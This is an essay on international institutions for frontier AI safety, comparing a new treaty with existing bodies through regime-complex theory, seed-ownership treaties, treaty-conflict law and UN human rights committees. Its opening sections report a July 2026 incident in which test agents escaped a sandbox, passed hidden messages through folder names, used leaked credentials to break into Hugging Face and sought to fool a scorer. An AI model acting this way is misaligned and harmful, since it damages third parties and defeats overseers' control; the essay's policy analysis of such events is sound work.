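# A new treaty or existing bodies: international institutions for frontier AI safety

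## The question, and what a regime complex is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Governments have met about the risks of these systems since 2023, but they disagree about which part of international law should cover them. One option is a new treaty with its own institution. Another is to give the work to existing bodies, above all those for human rights and trade. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) reports that there are more than 2,400 intergovernmental organisations and hundreds of thousands of international agreements. The choice therefore raises questions about AI and about what happens when states add another set of rules to the many that already exist.

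### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the American company OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day describe what happened. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But the agents shared a service from which they installed software packages. By 8 July they were leaving each other messages in the names of its folders, and soon they were using flaws in the service to reach the internet.

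On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

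In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks with no solution.

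There had been warnings at OpenAI. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody outside the company could have known this.

OpenAI invited the outside inquiry. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July, while METR's own account says the agreed scope started on 26 June, with nearly all the transcripts dating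 from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies. METR stands by its findings, but admits in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again affected judgement calls in the drafting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, which might take weeks or months.

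No treaty gave any international body the right to be told of the warnings in May, demand the transcripts or halt the test. Several bodies could claim authority over part of the matter. A human rights committee could ask whether a government had protected people from harm by a company. A trade panel could hear a complaint if a state had responded by closing its market to OpenAI's products. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention obliges states to punish people who intentionally break into computer systems, but it fits this case awkwardly because, on OpenAI's account, no human directed the agents.

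The incident is an imperfect test of international institutions. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, where courts and regulators had ordinary jurisdiction over them, so the gap was arguably in domestic law. But OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and then the developer and the victim may be in different countries. The same practical questions would arise in that case: who must report early signs, who may inspect the records, and who can order a test to stop.

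### Treaties, pledges and the difference between them

A treaty is a written agreement under international law that binds only its parties, the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. Some treaties let a state join while rejecting particular provisions, through a formal statement called a reservation. Soft law covers declarations, guidelines and codes that states or companies adopt without taking on a legal duty. It can still change behaviour, and later treaties often borrow its wording.

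A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties, creates institutions, and leaves the details to later agreements. These are usually protocols, which are themselves treaties and need fresh consent from every state that wants to join. The ozone treaties are the standard example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to little beyond cooperation and research, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set limits on particular chemicals.

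States also differ in how much checking they accept. Under the main human rights treaties, a committee of independent experts, called a treaty body, reads reports from governments and comments on them. Verification goes further by checking, through inspection, data or technical means, that a party is keeping its commitments. In its strong forms, inspectors may enter at times the party did not choose. METR's six days at OpenAI resembled an inspection in many ways, with access to raw transcripts and repeat visits, but depended entirely on the company's consent.

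Most commitments to test, report on, limit or secure frontier AI are soft law. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Governments have issued declarations since the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and later summits in Paris and New Delhi added more voluntary texts. None of these has an enforcement body, and a company can change its pledge without outside approval.

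Binding duties come mainly from national and regional law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties apply mostly to models that a company places on the European market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it is doubtful that the reporting duty applied to it.

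### Who owns a seed?

Political scientists use the word regime for the principles, rules and decision procedures that states share on one subject. In the textbook version, states address one problem through one negotiation that produces one treaty. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that this version fits fewer and fewer subjects. They defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Different groups of officials make the agreements in different places, and there is no accepted ranking to determine which agreement takes precedence when two conflict.

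Their example was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them. They separated raw material, such as a wild flower with a useful gene, from worked material, such as a variety that a breeder has improved or a drug that a company has made from the flower. For most of history, anyone who collected either kind could use it. There were exceptions (China guarded its silkworms until two monks smuggled some out), but this was the general rule, which lawyers later called common heritage.

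Plant breeders prompted the first international change. As commercial seed companies grew, they wanted protection against copying, and in 1961 a group of mainly industrialised states agreed the International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV, from its French acronym). It gave breeders a limited property right, under which competitors could not sell copies of a new variety but could use it to breed another. Raw plant material remained free, so a company could collect seed in a poor country, improve it, and charge farmers there for the improved variety.

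Genetic engineering made control of genetic resources more important in the 1970s, and in 1980 the United States Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism. Developing countries responded in another forum, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency with open membership and a large developing-country majority. In 1983 they led the FAO to adopt an Undertaking that declared all plant genetic resources, including bred varieties, the heritage of mankind. The Undertaking was not binding, but eight industrialised countries still entered reservations. A 1989 annex added an "agreed interpretation" that obscured the dispute without resolving it. Most of the objectors then joined, but the United States, Canada and Japan stayed out.

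Developing countries then turned against common heritage. By the late 1980s many people believed that rainforests held a fortune in undiscovered medicines, and a 1991 contract between the drug company Merck and a Costa Rican institute seemed to confirm it. Later analyses suggested that these values were much too high. But if genes were worth money, the countries that had them stood to lose by treating them as common heritage. A second FAO annex, in 1991, recognised the sovereign rights of states over their plant genetic resources, which was close to the opposite of the 1983 text. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 also recognised sovereign rights and added a duty to share the benefits with the country of origin. The United States disliked the sharing provisions and did not ratify the convention.

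While environment officials were finishing that convention, trade officials from nearly all the same states were negotiating the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS. There the United States could link patents to market access, which developing countries badly wanted. TRIPS, concluded in 1994, obliges members to protect plant varieties by patents, by an "effective *sui generis* system" (one designed specially for the purpose), or by both. It is also covered by the WTO's dispute procedure, which is far stronger than anything in the other agreements.

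| Agreement | Who dominated the talks | Raw material | Bred varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPOV, 1961 | Plant breeders in industrialised states | Free to all, by custom | Breeders' rights |
| FAO Undertaking, 1983 | Agriculture ministries; developing-country majority | Free to all | Free to all |
| FAO annex, 1991 | Agriculture ministries | Sovereign rights of states | No new property rule |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1992 | Environment ministries | Sovereign rights of states | Benefits shared with the country of origin |
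| TRIPS, 1994 | Trade and patent officials | No rule on ownership of wild plants | Patents, a special system, or both |

The dispute in the table was partly between rich and poor countries. But the biodiversity convention and the WTO had broadly the same members, and governments took one position through their environment ministers and another through their trade ministers. Raustiala and Victor count more than a dozen intergovernmental committees working on the subject by the 1990s.

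The contradictions eventually caused practical problems for the CGIAR, an international network of crop research centres that kept gene banks open to every breeder. Under the new rules, each sample might belong to a state. The centres first tried to carry on as before, or to separate samples collected before 1992 from later ones. Separating them was expensive and nearly unworkable, because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains from many countries. Profits from staple foods were also too small to justify the record-keeping.

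After about a decade of this, states negotiated another treaty at the FAO. It created a common pool for 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Breeders may draw on the pool, and those who commercialise a product from it must pay part of their profits into a conservation fund. Raustiala and Victor call it the 2002 treaty, but *What Kind of Goods Are Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture?* dates its adoption to 2001 and its entry into force to 2004. Two decades after the Undertaking, states had returned to something like common heritage for a limited list of crops.

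This history bears directly on the choice between a specialised AI body and a broad one. The FAO's narrow forum moved fast when the main states agreed, as in 1991, but sat largely idle for years when they did not. The broad negotiations, with public deadlines and many other issues at stake, always produced a text, though often a vague one that left the conflict for later. Negotiators had planned to review the TRIPS clause on plants in 1998, but the review had barely begun by the end of 2003. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had no earlier rules on ozone-depleting chemicals to work around and could write precise limits and dates.

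Raustiala and Victor studied only one case, seeds, which they concede is unusually intricate, and they presented their claims as conjectures that the case illustrates. Scholars have since applied the term "regime complex" to many other subjects, including climate change, forests, fisheries, trade, intellectual property and human trafficking (Orsini 2023). This shows that overlap between institutions is common, but not how much harm it does.

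### What states do with the overlap

The best-known response is forum shopping, which means choosing the available body most likely to decide in one's favour. In regime shifting, which is more ambitious, a state moves an issue to another body to change the rules themselves, as developing countries did when they took their objections to medicines patents from the WTO to the World Health Organization. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, by Alter and Meunier, distinguishes the two by whether the state wants a favourable decision on one problem or a different system of rules. A state doing either may use what Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency, writing a rule that contradicts a rule elsewhere so that other states have to reopen the question. They read the 1983 Undertaking as an example.

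Forum shopping is probably not the most important effect, and Alter and Meunier doubt that it is even the most common. In 2009 they identified five ways overlap changes politics. First, it makes implementation decisive, because a government facing two inconsistent rules can choose which to follow when it acts. Second, moves in one institution can alter positions in another, on purpose or by accident. Third, there is more to follow than any government can keep track of, so officials rely on rules of thumb and outside experts. Fourth, the same few specialists meet repeatedly, which builds trust but also encourages groupthink. Fifth, institutions compete for money and attention.

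Election monitoring, which Judith Kelley studies in the same collection, is the example of competition closest to AI testing. Many organisations observe elections, and none has final authority. Having many observers brings in more resources, and Kelley suspects that fewer governments would admit observers at all if the United Nations had a monopoly. But observers crowd into capitals, where the journalists are, and governments invite the friendly ones and quote whichever report suits them. If there were several AI evaluators, each dependent on a developer's invitation, evaluators and developers would face the same temptations.

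Scholars disagree about who gains from a regime complex. Alter and Raustiala report that several think it favours powerful states. Large states have the lawyers and travel budgets to follow a dozen treaty processes, and a powerful state gains leverage in one forum if it can threaten to leave for another. Alter and Raustiala also report the contrary finding that weaker states, campaigners and international officials can use the extra openings too. Overlap also blurs responsibility, because a government can point to its duties under one treaty to excuse its conduct under another, and institutions can blame each other. However, several bodies can try different solutions at once, and some progress is possible where no general agreement exists.

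Alter and Meunier expect complexity to matter little where states broadly agree on the problem and its solution, because they will then tidy up the rules. If states agreed on how to handle frontier AI, having many institutions would be a minor nuisance. Conclusions about the effects of complexity should also be limited because Alter and Raustiala, reviewing some fifteen years of research, found that scholars had mapped many regime complexes but had done much less to show how complexity shapes outcomes.

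Their review also casts doubt on the obvious remedy, a single institution that covers everything. Adding a body is often easier than reforming an old one, as when states created the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria although the World Health Organization had existed since 1948. A new encompassing body also tends to overlap with existing ones. Even the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came closest to succeeding, left fish stocks and territorial claims partly to other institutions. An AI institution would overlap from the start with existing rules on trade, privacy, weapons and crime.

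Four dimensions help in mapping the institutions that already deal with AI:

- **Scale** is the number of institutions with a claim to the subject.
- **Diversity** is how much they differ in kind, for example in legal force, membership or the part that companies play.
- **Density** is how far their members and subjects overlap, and how closely they are linked.
- **Hierarchy** is the extent to which some of them take precedence over others.

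The seed complex had moderate scale (five main institutions), considerable diversity, high density and almost no hierarchy. Raustiala and Victor made the absence of hierarchy part of their definition, but later scholars tend to treat hierarchy as a matter of degree, because in practice states defer to some institutions more than to others. Alter and Raustiala resist loosening the definition. They argue that without a settled ranking, one body can undo any decision made in another, and that this instability makes these systems distinctive.

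### When two treaties conflict

In most states, a constitution outranks a statute, and a supreme court can settle conflicts between laws. Treaties mostly have equal rank, with a few formal exceptions. Article 103 of the United Nations Charter puts duties under the Charter above duties under any other treaty, and a small set of fundamental norms known as *jus cogens*, such as the prohibition of genocide, overrides all treaties. Alter and Raustiala point out that even these claims to priority meet resistance. In the *Kadi* case, the European Union's highest court struck down a measure implementing Security Council sanctions because it violated rights under EU law.

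The main source for everything else is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. If one treaty is expressly subordinate to another, the other prevails. Otherwise, if all the parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one. If only some of them have joined, states that belong to both treaties follow the later one between themselves. A state that belongs to both and a state that belongs to only one follow the treaty they share.

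The treaties that cover seeds show how little Article 30 may settle. Suppose the biodiversity convention of 1992 and TRIPS of 1994 concern the same subject, which is debatable. India and Brazil belong to both, so between them TRIPS would prevail wherever the two are incompatible. The United States never ratified the biodiversity convention, so only TRIPS applies between it and India. But India owes everything in the convention to any state that joined it and stayed outside the WTO. India may owe the United States the opposite, and Article 30 leaves both duties in force.

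Under another principle, *lex specialis*, the more specific rule prevails over the more general one. This works well when a general treaty on shipping conflicts with a special treaty on oil tankers, but badly when each treaty is specific in a different respect. If an AI treaty had existed in July 2026, it would have been more specific about the technology, while a cybercrime treaty would have been more specific about the break-in. Raustiala and Victor note that such doctrines are often vague in application and leave substantial controversy about the result.

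Lawyers therefore try to interpret treaties in ways that avoid conflict. Under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. For example, a trade panel might use an environmental treaty to help interpret a WTO exception. The rule's reach depends on whether "the parties" means the two states in dispute or every member of the treaty being interpreted. The WTO panel on genetically modified crops took the second, stricter view in 2006. On that view, every member must share the outside rule, so a treaty with 60 parties will seldom influence how one with 160 is interpreted.

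The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafted the Vienna Convention, published a long study of these problems in the same year. Its study group, led by the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, was less alarmed about the fragmentation of international law than many had been. It recommended that judges and governments read overlapping rules as compatible wherever they reasonably can. Where they can't, the group said, a state with incompatible duties to different partners stays bound to each and is responsible for whichever duty it breaks. The group advised states to negotiate in such cases, and to include clear clauses in new treaties on how they relate to other treaties.

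A relationship clause is an article, or sometimes only a line in the preamble, that sets out how a treaty relates to others. Clear ones are hard to negotiate because the states that wanted the new treaty rarely want it to rank below the old ones. The biodiversity convention has a clause that preserves rights under "existing" agreements, which leaves it unclear whether the clause covers TRIPS, adopted two years later. When states negotiated a protocol to that convention, covering trade in modified organisms, they fought hard over a clause to protect WTO rules. They eventually agreed to state in the preamble that the protocol does not change anyone's existing rights and, in the next line, that it is not subordinate to other agreements. The FAO seed treaty has a very similar pair of sentences. Each side got the sentence it wanted, but together the two sentences give a judge little more guidance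 than Article 30 does.

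## The argument for one AI institution and the argument for many

The case for a standalone instrument on frontier AI, meaning a treaty with its own parties, duties and usually its own institution, rests on four premises:

1. Controlling the risks takes cross-border evaluation, incident reporting, verification and agreed limits.
2. Existing human rights and trade bodies cannot do this work, even with stretched mandates.
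3. States can agree a new instrument in time, and the states that host the leading developers will join it.
4. The gains of specialisation, which means giving the subject to a body with its own mandate, experts and procedures, exceed the costs of the added overlap.

The argument for a treaty depends on all four premises. A government could agree that frontier AI is dangerous and that no existing body can deal with it, and still oppose a treaty because it expects China or the United States to stay out, or because it thinks a weak institution might block a better one later.

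Much of the scholarly debate is about centralisation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define this as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Drawing on the history of other regimes, they found that a central body could have more political power and lower the cost of taking part, but could also be slow and brittle and have difficulty combining many members with strict duties. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either approach, depending on the design. They wrote before ChatGPT and considered AI issues ranging from driverless cars to autonomous weapons, so not all of their findings apply to a treaty on frontier AI alone.

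### A treaty with a conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and proposes its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty starts from training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The chips used for training come from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some chance of tracking them.

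AI safety institutes, which governments began setting up in 2023 to test models, would examine each model above a threshold at intervals during its development. They would have partial or full access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and safety management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. States would check on one another using customs and financial data, satellite images and on-site inspections. An international institution might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion, but enforcement would stay with the states. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

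Scholefield and colleagues name no figure for the threshold and leave the safety institutes to set and revise it. The earlier proposals they reviewed would begin regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Some proposals add higher thresholds. For example, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The conditional treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

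A compute threshold written into the treaty would soon be out of date, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think that thresholds may need revision every couple of months, and states can't amend a treaty nearly that fast. Leaving the number to technical bodies avoids this problem.

The condition may also make the treaty easier to sign, since a government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated can join expecting never to have to order a pause. But governments would then disagree about whether a risk is unacceptable. Because of security clearances, an institute may be able to run the most searching tests only on models from its own country, and other countries would have to accept its results. The United States and China would then each be trusting its main rival to judge that rival's own models and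 stop its own companies. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

The treaty would probably have applied to the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because its duties begin during development, whether or not a model is released. The security requirements in the proposals fit the incident less well. They are meant largely to keep attackers from stealing a model, but in July 2026 the models broke out during a test of dangerous capabilities. A treaty that requires more such tests would also need rules for containing them.

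### Whether anyone can perform the functions

Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons from the literature for governing frontier AI internationally. Verification needs cooperation because the hardware supply chain crosses borders. AI's harms also cross borders. And if each state regulates alone, competition may lead all of them to neglect safety.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look while development is so concentrated. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) observes that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to deal with the key risks. One could go further and say that two or three good national laws would be enough. The third reason answers this. A government that restrains its own companies wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, and it can't learn that from its own law. This supports verification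 between a few states, but it doesn't show that nearly two hundred need to belong to an institution.

A more difficult objection is that nobody yet knows how to do some of the work. The British safety institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and no one can list every dangerous capability in advance. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model with a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one with a high score may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. An international body with the power to order a pause would be acting on evidence that the developer's government could easily dispute.

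Some advocates reply that the burden of proof should shift to the developer, who would have to show that the model is safe, as in other high-risk industries. The developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. But Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to carry this burden, concede that nobody can yet supply the ideal evidence, an explanation of how a system reaches its conclusions. The side with the burden of proof loses most of the hard cases, so who carries it matters more than which tests are used.

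The first premise therefore holds better for some functions than for others. Incident reporting and the inspection of records can begin before the science of evaluation matures. An outside body could have read the warnings OpenAI had in May and June 2026 without settling how dangerous the models were. A specific event, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, would have to trigger the duty to report. If the duty depended on the company's own view of the event's seriousness, the June alarm might have gone unreported, since staff had advised that there was no need to stop the run.

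### Which existing bodies?

Writers who prefer existing institutions seldom rely on human rights or trade bodies, so even if those bodies cannot handle frontier AI, it doesn't follow that a new treaty is needed. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick divide the work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising national rules, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security. They expect several institutions with different members to serve each function, and they would adapt existing bodies more often than build new ones.

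Supporters of many institutions give three reasons: the functions are too different for one organisation, membership can vary with the issue, and work can begin without a treaty. AI, like electricity, enters every sector, so the experts in each sector should write its rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has started work on AI in nuclear power, and the World Health Organization has started work on AI in health.

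This argument is persuasive for the uses of AI, but less so for a frontier model, which may be dangerous before any sector has a use for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't working in health or aviation, and no sectoral regulator would have been watching them. Frontier risk falls mostly under the fourth function, where the measures that Klein and Patrick think are feasible soon are modest: codes of conduct, voluntary exchanges of information between militaries, and a system for warning of crises and responding to them. They found no existing institution that states could adapt for scientific understanding.

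Roberts and colleagues describe the present arrangement as a weak regime complex, in which many bodies work on AI but few work together. They would strengthen it through common goals set by an expert body, better information sharing, partnerships between institutions and procedures for resolving conflicts. For the economic and social effects of AI, they suggest the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as a stopgap source of expertise, preferably with a mandate from the more representative G20. They would allow new institutions to fill gaps, but as a secondary priority.

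UNESCO and the OECD are far from controlling frontier AI. All 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By March 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the recommended tools into practice, and the others faced no consequences. The OECD relies on indicators, rankings and peer pressure, which can influence a government that cares about its standing but don't give anyone the right to read a developer's logs.

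So the second premise still holds in the wider comparison, at least for inspection and binding limits, but it doesn't establish that the institution has to be new. The IAEA dates from 1957 and, as Roberts and colleagues note, gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. They argue that the bodies people want to copy for AI arose in very different geopolitical conditions. But the same history also shows that a new treaty can give its work to an existing organisation, and an AI treaty could do the same.

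### Time, and the two states that matter most

Critics attack the third premise hardest. The Carnegie Endowment paper says that treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Roberts and colleagues separate two kinds of obstacle. Some arise because no authority exists above states, so no state can be sure of the others' intentions. AI makes this worse because governments expect economic and military advantage from it. Others come from the institutions themselves, which now have more members and more complicated business than their procedures suit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, a Chinese delegate told the Security Council in 2023 that such controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

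Earlier treaties give little reason to expect a new one quickly. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries negotiated a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in eight months in 1947, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. They add that agreements on new technologies are especially hard where a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or where companies know far more than governments. Both are true of AI. When Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD.

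Negotiators also face a trade-off between breadth and depth, that is, between having many members and having strict duties. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement expected the United States Senate to reject a demanding treaty, so they settled on national pledges with few legal obligations, which the president could accept without Senate approval. The weaker terms applied to every other party too, and the United States later left anyway. A frontier AI treaty has less room for such a compromise, because a text that binds everybody except the main developers would achieve very little.

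One reply is to begin with few parties. The tariff figures suggest that the number of parties matters a good deal, though the later round also covered harder subjects. PauseAI, a campaign group, would prioritise the United States and China, then the European Union. Broad membership could come later. To encourage it, Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an international organisation that would certify states meeting its standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This could put real pressure on smaller countries to join, but it gives the United States and China a much weaker reason to start.

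In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas offer a different reply, a framework convention. They think an ordinary one would be the wrong choice, because it sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, which can take many years. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. For the biodiversity convention and its first two protocols, the gaps were ten and twenty-one years. The gap for the ozone treaties was only four months, but they are exceptional. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück argues that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and that the deadlock remains when they negotiate the protocols.

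Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention. It would cover AI broadly, with vague duties where states disagree and precise duties, subject to immediate verification, where they already agree. It would list the protocols that states must negotiate next, perhaps with deadlines, and link market access or a share in the benefits of AI to compliance. Villalobos and Maas worry that without such a convention, the United States and its allies might conclude one treaty on model safety, written to protect their lead, while China gathers the countries that feel excluded into another that emphasizes sharing the benefits.

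The hybrid would probably be easier to sign than a detailed treaty, but mainly because parts of it are vague. Its precise provisions are the ones that matter for frontier risk, and they would require the same agreement as a narrow treaty. Villalobos and Maas see growing support for red lines, and one of their examples is a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. The leading companies are now trying to build systems close to that description.

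The pessimists' evidence is also dated. Roberts and colleagues contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, where a shared belief in the danger had helped the IAEA, and in 2024 the Carnegie Endowment paper still called the existential risk from advanced AI theoretical. In the Hugging Face attack, agents did serious damage that nobody had ordered, although this doesn't prove the existential risk. Scholefield and colleagues thought the public and governments might respond only to concrete harm, so they wanted incident reporting first. If they're right, the prospects for a treaty depend partly on how much of the harm becomes known.

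### What one more institution would cost

Cihon and colleagues supply the best historical material on both sides of the fourth premise. A strong central body can influence rules well beyond its own subject. Drafters of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO. Where no one has that authority, institutions can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. This created a problem for the climate regime, and the parties took nearly thirty years to agree to phase them down. However, the WTO's influence also meant that environmental treaties lost trade measures that might have been useful. A powerful AI body could similarly deter human rights committees from dealing with AI.

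Central bodies also save money and effort. With one institution, a poor country or a campaign group has fewer meetings to attend, and the scarce specialists in machine learning needn't be spread over a dozen secretariats. But these savings come from replacing many bodies with one, and a standalone instrument usually replaces nothing. If states create one while the OECD, UNESCO and the standards organisations carry on as before, they add another set of meetings. Roberts and colleagues similarly expect new institutions to fragment the field further and dilute authority. Defenders of the fourth premise therefore have to argue that the new body would specialise in something the others can't do. They can make that case fairly easily for inspecting frontier developers, but it is much harder to make for general principles of AI ethics, which several organisations have already written.

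A single institution can also be brittle. A company can influence the rules more easily if it has only one body to lobby, and Roberts and colleagues think that an AI agency would be more exposed to this than the IAEA was, given the commercial interests involved. Old institutions also adapt badly. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s. A flagship AI institution that failed publicly could discredit later and better proposals, and one that lingered could block them. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". They don't think brittleness is inevitable, because states can require regular renegotiation, set expiry dates, or build the institution from parts that they can add and replace separately. Scattered institutions can be captured too, because a rich company or state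 can send people to all of them.

Scholars of international law and politics have argued for longer about whom fragmentation serves. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that it favours powerful states, which prefer many narrow agreements because these make it hard for weaker states to form coalitions across issues. Daniel Drezner argued similarly in 2009 that when overlapping rules make obligations unclear, outcomes depend more on power. Robert Keohane and David Victor, writing about climate change in 2011, defended loose regime complexes on the grounds that they can adapt better than a single comprehensive regime to new knowledge and to states' different interests.

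The history of forum shopping in Cihon and colleagues mostly supports the case for a single institution. The United States led most of the successful moves from one forum to another. When developing countries wanted the United Nations trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property, industrialised states pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite the developing countries' protests. There are exceptions, such as the landmines ban, which campaigners and sympathetic governments obtained by leaving a slow forum for a new one. In AI, companies can forum-shop too. Leading firms took part in the OECD's expert group and seemed to give United Nations meetings less priority, and Roberts and colleagues count four international bodies writing AI standards that a company can choose from.

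A single institution would not necessarily protect weaker states. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are all centralised, and the United States backed all three. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that these institutions' strength may simply reflect American power. The same suspicion would apply to an AI treaty negotiated first between the United States and China, which is the fastest route under the third premise. Smaller states might still prefer such a treaty to having no rules, but they would be joining an institution whose main terms others had set.

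The argument for adaptability relies mostly on the example of climate policy. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a comprehensive agreement, attention shifted to action by cities, companies and groups of states. Roberts and colleagues argue that AI governance should learn from this without first repeating the decades of failure. They admit that AI involves more rivalry between states, but they don't discuss a second difference. Governments can measure emissions and compare results, so they can learn from each other's poor policies. Much of what goes wrong with frontier models happens inside companies, and other regulators can't learn from incidents they never hear about. A loose complex of institutions may therefore need at least one strong common rule, on reporting, before it can adapt as its defenders expect.

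Separate institutions sometimes combine on their own. The general trade agreement of 1947 and several regional and sectoral treaties eventually coalesced into the WTO, but this took decades. For AI, Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether anyone fills the gaps. The early warnings at OpenAI are evidence that the gap in reporting was still open six years after the recommendation.

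## The United Nations human rights treaty bodies

The second premise in the argument for a treaty is that existing human rights and trade bodies can't control frontier AI, even if their mandates are stretched. The main human rights bodies are the treaty bodies, committees that meet in Geneva and each oversee one treaty. Their history is also evidence on the fourth premise, about the drawbacks of overlap, because states have added specialised human rights treaties since 1965 and have never merged the committees.

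### Nine treaties and ten committees

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding. States later put its contents into two general treaties, one on civil and political rights such as life, liberty and privacy, and one on economic, social and cultural rights such as health, work and education. Seven more treaties protect particular groups or deal with particular abuses. Each of the nine core treaties has its own committee. A tenth body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, visits prisons and other places of detention under a protocol to the torture convention.

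| Core treaty | Adopted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1965 | Party | Party |
| Civil and political rights | 1966 | Party | Signed only |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 1966 | Signed only | Party |
| Discrimination against women | 1979 | Signed only | Party |
| Torture | 1984 | Party | Party |
| Rights of the child | 1989 | Signed only | Party |
| Migrant workers | 1990 | Neither | Neither |
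| Persons with disabilities | 2006 | Signed only | Party |
| Enforced disappearance | 2006 | Neither | Neither |

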